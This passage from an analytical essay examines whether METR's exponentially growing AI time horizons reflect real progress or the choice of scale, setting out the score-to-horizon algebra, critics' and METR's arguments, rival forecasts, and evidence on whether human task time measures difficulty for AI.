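For models tested on the same suite, then, a time horizon adds very little to a benchmark score. In its note, METR similarly describes the measure as a way to convert benchmark performance into something more intuitive, using human calibration data.

"Scores alone" is a slightly misleading description of what shash42 used, because converting scores to horizons also requires the human data on task lengths. A score of 70% means a horizon of about two hours on a suite from 1 to 1,024 minutes, and about two minutes on a suite from 1 to 1,024 seconds. Without the lengths, nobody could tell these two results apart or place models from different suites on one plot.

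The pace of the trend is also an empirical finding that no choice of curve could have produced. In the thread, shash42 asked what would have kept the exponential from appearing, and suggested that models would have had to stay at a similar accuracy for months. Another commenter said that solving one more task continues the trend only if it happens at the right time. On a suite as wide as TH1, doubling every 207 days requires a gain of roughly 10 points a year. METR could instead have found gains of 5 points a year, which would have doubled the horizon about every 14 months, or gains that shrank each year, which would have bent the line downwards.

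These results don't show whether the step from o3 to Opus 4.5 is better described as a nine-point rise in score or a threefold rise in time horizon. Both figures come from the same passes and fails, so choosing between them requires some other reason to prefer one scale.

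## Judging whether the exponential is a finding or a choice of scale

Arguments about METR's plot tend to mix up three claims. The first is that the method turns any progress into an exponential, which is false. The second is that the logarithmic scale is arbitrary, which is partly true. The third is about whether the trend will continue, which neither the algebra nor the choice of scale can settle.

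### Scores that would have broken the trend

The horizon calculation does not use release dates, so the shape of the trend depends on how quickly scores rose from year to year.

Suppose the best agents had gained 20 points in one year, 10 in the next and 5 in the year after that. On the suite from 1 to 1,024 minutes, where each 10 points of score is one doubling by the short formula, METR would have found this:

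| Year | Raw score | Horizon | Doublings that year | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16 minutes | | |
| 1 | 60% | 64 minutes | 2 | 48 |
| 2 | 70% | 128 minutes | 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 75% | 181 minutes | 0.5 | 53 |

The doubling time goes from six months to a year and then to two years, so the line on METR's logarithmic plot bends towards the horizontal. Growth is close to linear, averaging a little over 50 minutes a year. Correcting for the ends of the suite (with k = 0.6) changes the number of doublings per year to 2.2, 1.2 and 0.6, so the line still bends. The same task suite and the same S-shaped curve can therefore produce a trend that is not exponential.

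The real plot also bends, but upwards. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after TH1.1 came out, puts growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. On a suite as wide as TH1, scores would rise by roughly 20 points a year at the faster rate and by 9 or 10 at the slower one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on why AI progress is so hard to measure, finds the same bend in the raw scores, which rise along a straight line until about 2024 and along a steeper one afterwards. If the method forced a fixed exponential, it could not have given two different rates.

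Lewis suspects that the suite itself causes some of the bend. The bend comes at a score of about 25%, roughly where agents run out of SWAA's very short tasks and start to make headway on HCAST. A longer task is a bit like a chain of short ones, so a small improvement at each step produces a large improvement on the whole task. Even if agents improved at a constant rate, their scores could rise faster once they reached HCAST. This might explain one speed-up where the two sets of tasks meet, but it would not explain a further one among models that already pass nearly everything in SWAA. Without SWAA, horizons doubled every 172 days for models from 2023 to early 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days, although it comes from a different suite.

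### What an S-shaped rise in scores looks like

Scores on a benchmark usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. This pattern favors the critics most, because it converts to very nearly exponential growth in time horizons.

The next table assumes that the log-odds of the score rise by one each year, so the score follows a logistic curve over time. The suite again covers ten doublings (W = 10), and the slope is 0.7, the value shash42 used.

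| Year | Raw score | Horizon | Doublings since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 24 seconds | |
| 1 | 12% | 1.3 minutes | 1.7 |
| 2 | 27% | 5.5 minutes | 2.1 |
| 3 | 50% | 32 minutes | 2.5 |
| 4 | 73% | 3.1 hours | 2.5 |
| 5 | 88% | 13 hours | 2.1 |
| 6 | 95% | 43 hours | 1.7 |

This line is not quite straight, although it would look straight with a dozen models scattered around it. The horizon grows by 2.7 doublings a year at a score of 50% but by only 1.4 far out at either end, so the line is nearly twice as steep in the middle. The bend is more obvious on a wider suite. With TH1's 17 doublings and a slope of 0.6, the middle would be about 2.6 times as steep as the ends.

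A critic could fairly say, then, that an ordinary benchmark history would have given METR a nearly straight line. But the algebra also works in the other direction. If horizons double every six months, starting from 15 seconds, the yearly scores on the ten-doubling suite would be 3%, 10%, 23%, 41%, 59%, 77%, 90% and 97%. Someone who saw only these scores would think that progress had peaked in the middle years and was now slowing, when agents had been improving at the same rate throughout and the suite was running out of tasks they could fail.

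An exponential horizon and an S-shaped score imply each other, so the slowdown in scores doesn't show that the exponential is an artefact, or vice versa.

The horizon still has an advantage over the score, which depends heavily on which tasks the designers included. An agent with a 32-minute horizon scores 50% on the suite of tasks lasting from 1 to 1,024 minutes. If the designers made every task eight times longer, the same agent would score 23%, but its measured horizon should still be 32 minutes. A gain of ten points a year therefore depends on both the agents and the suite, whereas a yearly doubling of the horizon should hold on any suite of similar tasks that covers the right lengths.

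That "ought to" depends on human time tracking difficulty evenly, and Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch between 2 and 30 minutes where it hardly tracks difficulty. Also, not every benchmark can produce METR's trend. In the thread under *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher who worked on the suite says that a benchmark needs task lengths spanning many orders of magnitude, and that an exactly log-uniform spread matters less. When METR tried to extend the method to existing benchmarks in other fields, many covered too narrow a range to show how scores and horizons were related. In some of the others, task length was a poor guide to how difficult the tasks were for models.

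### Lewis's objection to every scale

Lewis thinks that even if horizons have doubled every few months, nobody is in a position to say that AI capability has grown exponentially.

The objection concerns the type of scale a measurement uses. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius isn't the absence of heat. We would need a ratio scale for capability to say that it is growing exponentially, and at least an interval scale to say that progress is speeding up.

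According to Lewis, two gaps separate a test result from a claim about capability. One is between the result and the trait the test measures, and the other is between that trait and what people care about. Rankings usually stay correct across both gaps. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. The size of a difference stays correct only if the result matches the trait, and the trait matches what people care about, extremely closely. Running is one of the rare cases where this is true, so a person who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

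Lewis applies this to the measures people use for AI:

- Chess-style ratings give exact odds of winning, and in a game, winning is more or less what being good means. A model that beats another on coding problems 999 times out of 1,000 is not thereby a thousand times better at writing software.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one ability number. It assumes that the same S-shaped curve connects ability and score on every benchmark, and this assumption determines how far apart two models end up. Other curves fit the scores about as well and give different distances.
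- The error in predicting the next word of a text has a natural unit, but halving it doesn't make a model twice as capable, just as a person with twice the vocabulary isn't twice as clever.

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* raises the same concern as *General capability*. It recommends treating benchmarks made of miscellaneous tasks as rough orderings, no longer extending trend lines on them, and putting more work into benchmarks whose units are fairly natural.

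Time horizons seem to meet that last request, since hours have a true zero and a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. Lewis calls them perhaps the best attempt so far but doubts that they measure capability on a ratio scale, because of how human completion times behave. Research on how long people take to answer test questions finds that the times vary by multiples rather than fixed amounts, and that a more able person is faster by a roughly constant factor. METR saw something similar when its engineers completed maintenance tasks from METR's codebase about ten times faster than contractors did. If human completion time rises exponentially with task difficulty, an AI that handles steadily more difficult tasks will have an exponentially growing horizon because of how people work, not because of anything in the AI.

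Lewis then considers what would follow from the opposite view, that capability is proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so one routine upgrade would have added more capability (426 minutes) than the whole history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis admits that the first example may be unfair, since the error bars at that length are enormous and the upgrade is only 40% as large as everything before it if we use 80% horizons. But every exponential leads to comparisons like these, because the most recent doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined, whatever the doubling time, and any longer stretch adds more.

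A reader made a related objection in the thread under *How to game the METR plot*. Human completion times might span many orders of magnitude in most benchmarks, if anyone measured them. Steady gains on any of these benchmarks would then count as exponential growth in capability, which may be a reason to doubt the method. The reader also imagined METR testing people. If Alice passed 75% of the tasks and Bob passed 65%, it would be strange to call Alice three times as good an engineer as Bob.

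### METR's replies

The METR researcher answered that, in everyday experience, the time a task takes seems to grow exponentially with how complex it feels. A task at one level of complexity breaks down into several tasks at the level below. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each task contains three from the level below, each step up in complexity triples the time.

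This is a good reason to put task length on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling then stands for a fixed amount of extra complexity, but it's a weaker reason to say that capability is growing exponentially. If an agent climbs one level a year, the complexity it can handle grows steadily while the length of the tasks it can complete grows exponentially, which is very nearly what Lewis says. The two agree about how complexity and task length are related but disagree about which to call "capability".

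The METR curve gives a doubling of the time horizon a definite meaning. With a slope of 0.6, doubling an agent's horizon multiplies its odds of success on every task by about 1.8, however long the task or strong the agent. METR's data support this fairly well, since using a single slope for all agents predicted held-out results better than using separate ones. Lewis accepts that a statistical model of this kind can have a true interval scale. But the intervals are in the odds of passing the test's tasks, and converting those odds into general capability is as uncertain as before.

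The researcher also replied to the complaint that Opus 4.5 didn't feel three times as capable as models from earlier in the year. Someone who gives a long job to an agent with twice the horizon needs to step in half as often. But each time they do, the agent has written about twice as much code and failed in more complicated ways, and they understand less of what it was doing. The parts of the job the agent doesn't touch take as long as before. The researcher would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made such work only about 1.2 times faster on average.

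If that guess is right, Lewis's examples seem much less odd. Going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, which would make a user about 27% faster, a plausible figure for a good upgrade. Usefulness would still grow exponentially, but more slowly than the horizon. Doubling a user's speed would take 3.8 doublings of the horizon, or about 14 months at the latest pace. Usefulness grows exponentially if it rises as any fixed power of the horizon, so capability need not be proportional to the horizon. The growth would not be exponential if usefulness rose only with the horizon's logarithm, which means by a fixed amount per doubling.

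Nobody has measured which of these is nearer the truth. Lewis points to METR's studies of software engineers, in which AI went from making them 20% slower to making them about 20% faster (with many caveats) while horizons rose from about one hour to five. Two estimates are too few to determine a curve, but they do rule out a fivefold gain in productivity from a fivefold gain in horizon. Lewis concludes that economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, are the least bad guide to how much has changed.

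### The same progress as an error rate

There is another way to see why an exponential horizon and a flattening score can describe the same agents. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work from the MIT FutureTech group, use a simple model in which a task consists of n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find the longest task it can complete with probability q, we set this equal to q and solve for n:

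n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

The approximation holds when ε is small. For a 50% horizon, −ln q is about 0.69, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.5% the horizon is 138 steps, and at 99.75% it is 277. Gains in per-step accuracy of half a percentage point and then a quarter of a point each double the horizon, which has no upper limit even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

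Fogelson and colleagues argue that neither number is the right one in general, and that the choice depends on what someone wants from the agent. They imagine one software engineer who has to check the agent's code at regular intervals and wants each stretch of work to be right, and another who wants to hand over the longest job it can do at a tolerable risk of failure. Suppose the first engineer checks after every task that would take a person an hour. On METR's curve (with k = 0.6), the success rate rises from 77% to 86%, 92% and 95% as the agent's horizon goes from 4 hours to 8, 16 and 32. This engineer soon stops caring about upgrades, while the second can hand over jobs twice as long each time.

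The distinction matters for policy because it affects whether we should expect cheap models to catch up with expensive ones. Fogelson and colleagues compare the leading models with models trained on a small fixed budget, which also improve as hardware and algorithms get better. They prove that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to nothing. In an illustration built on METR's data, the same underlying trend produces a gap in time horizon that keeps growing and gaps in success on 4-minute, 1-hour and 4-hour tasks that widen for a while and then close.

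The step model also suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, and developers have been increasing that compute exponentially, so error rates should fall exponentially over time and horizons should rise exponentially. This explains the exponential shape better than the speed of growth. By the paper's estimate, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, and no company has been multiplying its training compute by 90 every seven months, let alone every four. Either better training methods account for much of the growth, or the model is too simple.

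Treating errors at each step as independent is a simplification. METR's agents usually pass or fail all their runs of a given task, which independent errors would not produce. It is more realistic to read ε as the share of steps that an agent doesn't know how to do. Longer tasks are then more likely to contain a step where the agent fails every time, and the formula still describes the average over many tasks.

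### Forecasts from the same data

The discussion so far is about how to describe past progress. Someone could accept METR's scale and still expect the trend line to flatten next year.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that growth in time horizons was already slowing. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted a logistic curve of horizon against release date. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as METR records them, the curves typically miss by about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

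Ge and colleagues' comparison of their sigmoid with METR's exponential is less impressive than it looks, for a reason they give themselves. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising errors in the horizon, while METR fitted the exponential by minimising errors in the horizon's logarithm. Measured in minutes, estimating a 5-minute horizon as 10 minutes is as large an error as estimating a 160-minute horizon as 165. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and those from 2019 to 2023 hardly affect it. An exponential fitted to logarithms was bound to do badly when errors were measured in minutes. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on models left out of the fit.

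Later models have provided that test. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The longest horizons then were somewhere between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138, so the fitted ceiling must be around three to five hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the paper. Cotra gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling.

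Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which at least has a mechanism. They treat an AI's horizon as the product of two technologies: the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. As long as a new technology takes off when the previous one levels off, the product's growth continues to look exponential. They prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth is exponential before the first inflection point, its rate falls gradually as each technology matures, and growth stops after the last inflection point.

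When Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's results, it put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and predicted one for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. Actual time horizons have kept growing. The latest reported doubling time, from November 2026, is 3.6 months, and the leading AI model's horizon is about a working week. Defenders of the model could reply that a new breakthrough must have arrived, and Ge and colleagues say that growth will continue if breakthroughs do. But unless someone can identify the breakthroughs in advance, the model allows for almost any outcome.

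According to METR, an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. METR also considered and rejected a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so as long as growth shows no sign of slowing, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sound reason for not publishing a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

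How little the past data restrict the future is clearest in Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Using the results on TH1.1, Moss tried four paths for the models' ability over time. Ability here is on the logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in horizons. A quadratic path lets growth accelerate, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating path levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well when Moss scored them on how well they would predict results left out of the fit. The dates at which they cross a given horizon are far apart:

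| Path of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
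| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

(Some forecasters have used a time horizon of 125 years as the point at which AI could automate coding.) Moss warns that even these intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

A METR researcher objected that TH1.1 covers only fairly recent models. METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the researcher expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit that whole period best. Moss reran the analysis with the older models included. The four paths still fit about equally well, and none fit the change of pace around 2024 well. Korenblit, a data science student who followed up the work, then tried a line with a bend in it. The best fit put the bend in early 2024, but it was only slightly better than the straight line, so Korenblit said the result leaned toward a bend without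 clearly favoring it.

More models of the same kind won't necessarily help, since the four paths are similar in the past and diverge mainly in the future. The events of 2026 are evidence against an early ceiling and weak evidence for acceleration. Moss's straight line had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, and the latest reported figure is just below that interval. The suite is new and the human times are mostly estimates, so a gap that small could easily come from the measurements.

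Forecasters who relied on the trend have mostly underestimated growth. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up so much of computing budgets that companies could no longer expand it as quickly. In November 2026 the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year. The argument about budgets may yet prove right, and a forecast of a slowdown needs an argument of this kind, because the curve alone is no reason to expect one.

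The trend has continued for tasks whose answers can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review on METR's latest results, which include tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics, so two jobs that take a person equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

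## Checking that human time measures difficulty for AI

A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* argues that what is hard for people need not be hard for machines, using an example similar to this one. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 small multiplications, while multiplying a nine-digit number by a one-digit number takes nine. A ten-digit calculator handles both equally well, because it only fails when the answer doesn't fit on the display. We could still turn the calculator's score on a multiplication test into a time horizon, but we couldn't learn from the horizon which problems the calculator gets wrong.

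A time horizon adds information to a raw benchmark score only if human time predicts which tasks an agent fails, and does so about equally well at every task length. Otherwise, doubling the horizon from 5 to 10 minutes would be a different achievement from doubling it from 5 to 10 hours.

### How well length predicts failure on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and fitted a straight line to the averages against the logarithm of human time. Success fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time. The line had an R² of 0.83, meaning that human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success between tasks.

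shash42 suspected that the line fitted well only because of SWAA, the set of tasks that take people a few seconds. Another reader reran the calculation without SWAA, and R² fell to 0.51. On HCAST alone it was 0.48. The line itself hardly changed, falling by 7.6 points per doubling instead of 7.2.

Most of the drop in R² may come from the narrower range of task lengths, so it may count less against METR than it seems to. R² is the share of the variation between tasks that length explains, and a narrower range of lengths leaves less for length to explain. A METR researcher pointed out in the thread that if every task took 47 minutes, R² would be zero, because length could not explain why models passed some tasks and failed others.

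We can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose the success rate falls by 7 percentage points each time task length doubles, and individual tasks scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 16 points. If task lengths are spread evenly over 17 doublings, R² is 0.82. Over eight doublings, from 4 minutes to 17 hours, it is 0.50, and over four doublings it is 0.20. Most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, so the shorter range alone would produce roughly the drop in R² from 0.83 to about 0.5.

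The researcher added that METR built SWAA partly for this reason. Adding very short tasks should raise R² if length matters and lower it if it doesn't. But SWAA tasks, such as picking the right file from a list of four, differ from HCAST tasks, such as debugging a simulation, in kind as well as length. Some of the difference in success could therefore come from the format. The nearly identical slope among the longer tasks suggests that format isn't the main cause.

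Still, about half of the variation in models' success on the longer tasks is not explained by length. Kwa and colleagues scored these tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as an environment that changes during the task or a resource that can run out. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. The trend over time was similar for the more and less messy tasks, so messiness seems to lower success without slowing its growth.

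Different models also tend to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so researchers can estimate how difficult a task is for AI without timing anyone. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this with an item-response model, using only models' passes and fails on several benchmarks. On METR's 170 tasks, the estimated difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81, with SWAA included). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

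Liu and colleagues then used this line to predict human times on other benchmarks from the AI results alone. On Cybench, a set of problems from cybersecurity contests, R² was 0.45, and 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human time. They left out problems that no model had solved. Their method also gives a doubling time of about six months, but this only weakly confirms METR's trend because the method uses METR's own tasks to convert difficulty to hours.

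### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

A strong correlation over the whole range can hide a stretch where length hardly matters. Nguyen and Fithian looked for one in METR's data.

With a common slope, METR's curve gives log-odds of success of k(H − x), where H and x are the base-2 logarithms of the horizon and the task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced x with a function f(x), which converts length into difficulty:

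log-odds of success = k(A − f(x))

Here A is the model's ability, measured in the same units as difficulty. The function can be any smooth curve that never falls, and it is the same for every model. If it is a straight line, METR's version is right. METR had already fitted a separate flexible curve (a spline) to each model, and these predicted no better than the usual S-shape. Nguyen and Fithian think a shared curve succeeds because it combines the evidence from all the models.

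They also fitted a fuller item-response model, in which a task can be harder or easier than expected from its length. A task's difficulty is f(x) plus one random amount for its family and another for the task itself. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

By all twelve measures of accuracy, both versions predicted results on hidden task families better than METR's straight line did. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

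Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, which can distort a trend in time horizons. Suppose difficulty rises by only one unit in total between 2 and 30 minutes, but by one unit per doubling of human time elsewhere. If the best models gain one unit of ability every seven months, their horizon takes about 6 months to go from 3 minutes to 30, and about 23 months to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a reader of the plot would think that progress had been almost four times as fast during the earlier one.

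Nguyen and Fithian show the same thing with success rates. A model with a 15-minute horizon succeeds only slightly more often than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Elsewhere on the plot, a similar ratio between horizons corresponds to a much larger improvement in success rates.

### Minutes as labels for ability

METR's published plot shows no such leap between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison of abilities and horizons explains why.

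Their model finds a horizon in two steps. It first estimates an AI's ability A from the results on all the tasks. The horizon is then the task length whose difficulty equals A, so its logarithm is f⁻¹(A). METR's version has no f, so ability and the logarithm of the horizon are the same number. The rescaled abilities that almost matched METR's horizons come from the first step alone.

They match because ability depends on results across the whole suite, so a flat stretch of about four doublings has little effect on it. The length at which a model passes half its tasks depends much more on its results near that length. A point at 4 minutes on METR's plot is therefore best read as a position on an ability scale labelled in minutes. The model's actual success rate on four-minute tasks could differ considerably from 50%.

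Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if the conversion isn't straight, nobody should call the plotted number a time horizon, though it may still be a good measure of ability. This supports the critics' view that METR's plot shows something very close to a rescaled score. It also means the flat stretch doesn't undermine the trend, since steady growth in ability shows up as a straight line whether or not four-minute tasks are easier than fifteen-minute ones. The match would have failed if f had been far from straight over the whole suite, so the minutes are reasonable labels outside the flat stretch.

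Nguyen and Fithian see no particular reason for the nearly straight relationship to continue on longer tasks, such as those Kinniment and colleagues have since added.

### Errors in the human times

The scale can also be uneven because people take different amounts of time on the same task. Contractors needed far longer than METR's own engineers to repair METR's code. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on the same repairs, the agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the engineers' times predicted. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an hour for a skilled person who is new to the code.

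A uniform error in the human times leaves the doubling time unchanged, but errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort it. This appears to have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. They fall furthest below contractors' actual times on the easiest tasks, which makes weak models' horizons too short and growth from weak to strong models look faster than it was.

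METR's own times could contain errors of this kind. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which has little effect on the trend. But if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this. In the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a usable measured time, and METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks lack measured times. A METR staff member has pointed out that misjudging how long those tasks take would distort how much the trend appeared to accelerate in 2025.

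### Would any benchmark show the trend?

Critics say that steady progress on any benchmark would look like exponential growth in horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) allows a partial test of this, because it applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks as well as METR's own suite.

METR ran almost no new experiments and worked mainly from published scores, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Where a benchmark reported results for individual tasks or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR estimated each model's horizon and slope together. Where only a total score was available, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. When METR tried this method on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons. shash42 later used essentially the same method on that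 suite.

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. METR considered this relationship between task length and failure too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

| Kind of task | Horizon of the best models in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
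| Software, competition maths and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Estimated from the distance between human interventions | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

In every domain with a usable horizon, growth was exponential or slightly faster. The critics are right about part of this result, because where METR had only total scores, it assumed that longer tasks were harder. Steadily rising scores would then have produced an exponential even if length made no difference to difficulty. But the method did not determine the growth rate. The horizon for competition maths doubled around every three months, while Tesla's took about seven times as long.

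The assumed slope can also distort how fast time horizons appear to grow. If the log-odds of success rise by d a year on every task, the horizon doubles d/k times a year, where k is the slope, so assuming a flatter curve makes the same improvement look like faster doubling. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, has a true slope well above 0.6. When METR used 0.6 instead, as if the true slope were unknown, the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini produced a much longer horizon and the estimated trend was too steep.

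Later work on computer use has supplied some of the evidence METR lacked. Longer tasks were also harder for AI in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several websites, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 20% to 24% of the time on tasks of less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of around two and a half hours, and every model in the comparison failed on anything longer.

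Even among tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy, judged by the average share of the work that five models got right. Both percentages are multiples of a ninth, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks. A person easily closes a pop-up that drifts across the screen, but an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to general computer use.

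This fits METR's finding that horizons are far shorter for computer use than for software. With a slope of 0.6, a 22% success rate on half-hour tasks would imply a horizon of about 7 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours. A horizon applies only to a particular kind of task, so we can infer little from an agent's software horizon about how long a task it can handle elsewhere.

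### Long videos and expensive repairs

Video questions are METR's clearest example of tasks whose length doesn't measure their difficulty. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take 1 minute and 42 minutes as typical lengths, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by only about 0.14 each time the length doubles. Extending that curve to 50% accuracy gives a horizon of about a day, although the longest videos last an hour. METR made a similar calculation, got more than 1,000 minutes, and treated the result as a reason not to use a horizon for this benchmark.

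Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question. To account for this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with notes on which parts of the video are relevant. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps. A question may depend on two or three moments whether the video lasts five minutes or an hour. Video length also doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer, since they can skip ahead. METR had no human times for these questions, so the result is evidence against video length as a measure of difficulty for AI but doesn't test human time.

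The number of steps does predict failure in *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI assistants that work with images as well as text. It measured task length by the number of actions in a reference solution and ran eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Within a family, the success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest (95% interval 29 to 58). *InteractiveWorld* warns that this association doesn't prove that length causes the failures. But the result fits the idea that human time measures difficulty for AI when it reflects how many things an agent has to get right.

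The result on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is harder to explain. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to the price a client paid for each job, although one would expect expensive jobs to take longer. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble the tasks in its own suite, and six months later it still had no explanation. Price may not reflect how long these jobs take people, or the time they take may not reflect how difficult they are for AI. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would help settle which. Meanwhile, METR recommends reporting the share of the total money that a model earns, or its average score.

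### Ordinary office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to human time as a general measure of difficulty. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, keeping those with a substantial text component, and had 41 language models attempt examples of them. People with experience of the work estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

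Success hardly depended on task length. Tasks ten times as long had log-odds of success only 0.27 lower, which is a drop of 6.6 percentage points from a success rate of 60%. The slope is 0.08 per doubling of length, compared with METR's typical 0.6. At that slope, tasks would have to become about 20 billion times longer for success to fall from 80% to 20%. If the starting length were one minute, the longer tasks would take more than 30,000 years.

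Part of the contrast comes from combining all the models in one curve. When Mertens and colleagues did the same with METR's data, the slope was 1.08 per tenfold increase in length, or 0.33 per doubling. The curve for the office tasks is still only a quarter as steep.

They tested several possible explanations:

- METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which models nearly always pass. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowered its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.
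- People may have estimated the times badly, which would flatten the curve. To account for the whole difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.
- Combining models of different strength could hide steeper individual curves. With few exceptions, the separate curves were no steeper.
- Combining occupations could do the same. The slopes did vary, but in about half of the job families they were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

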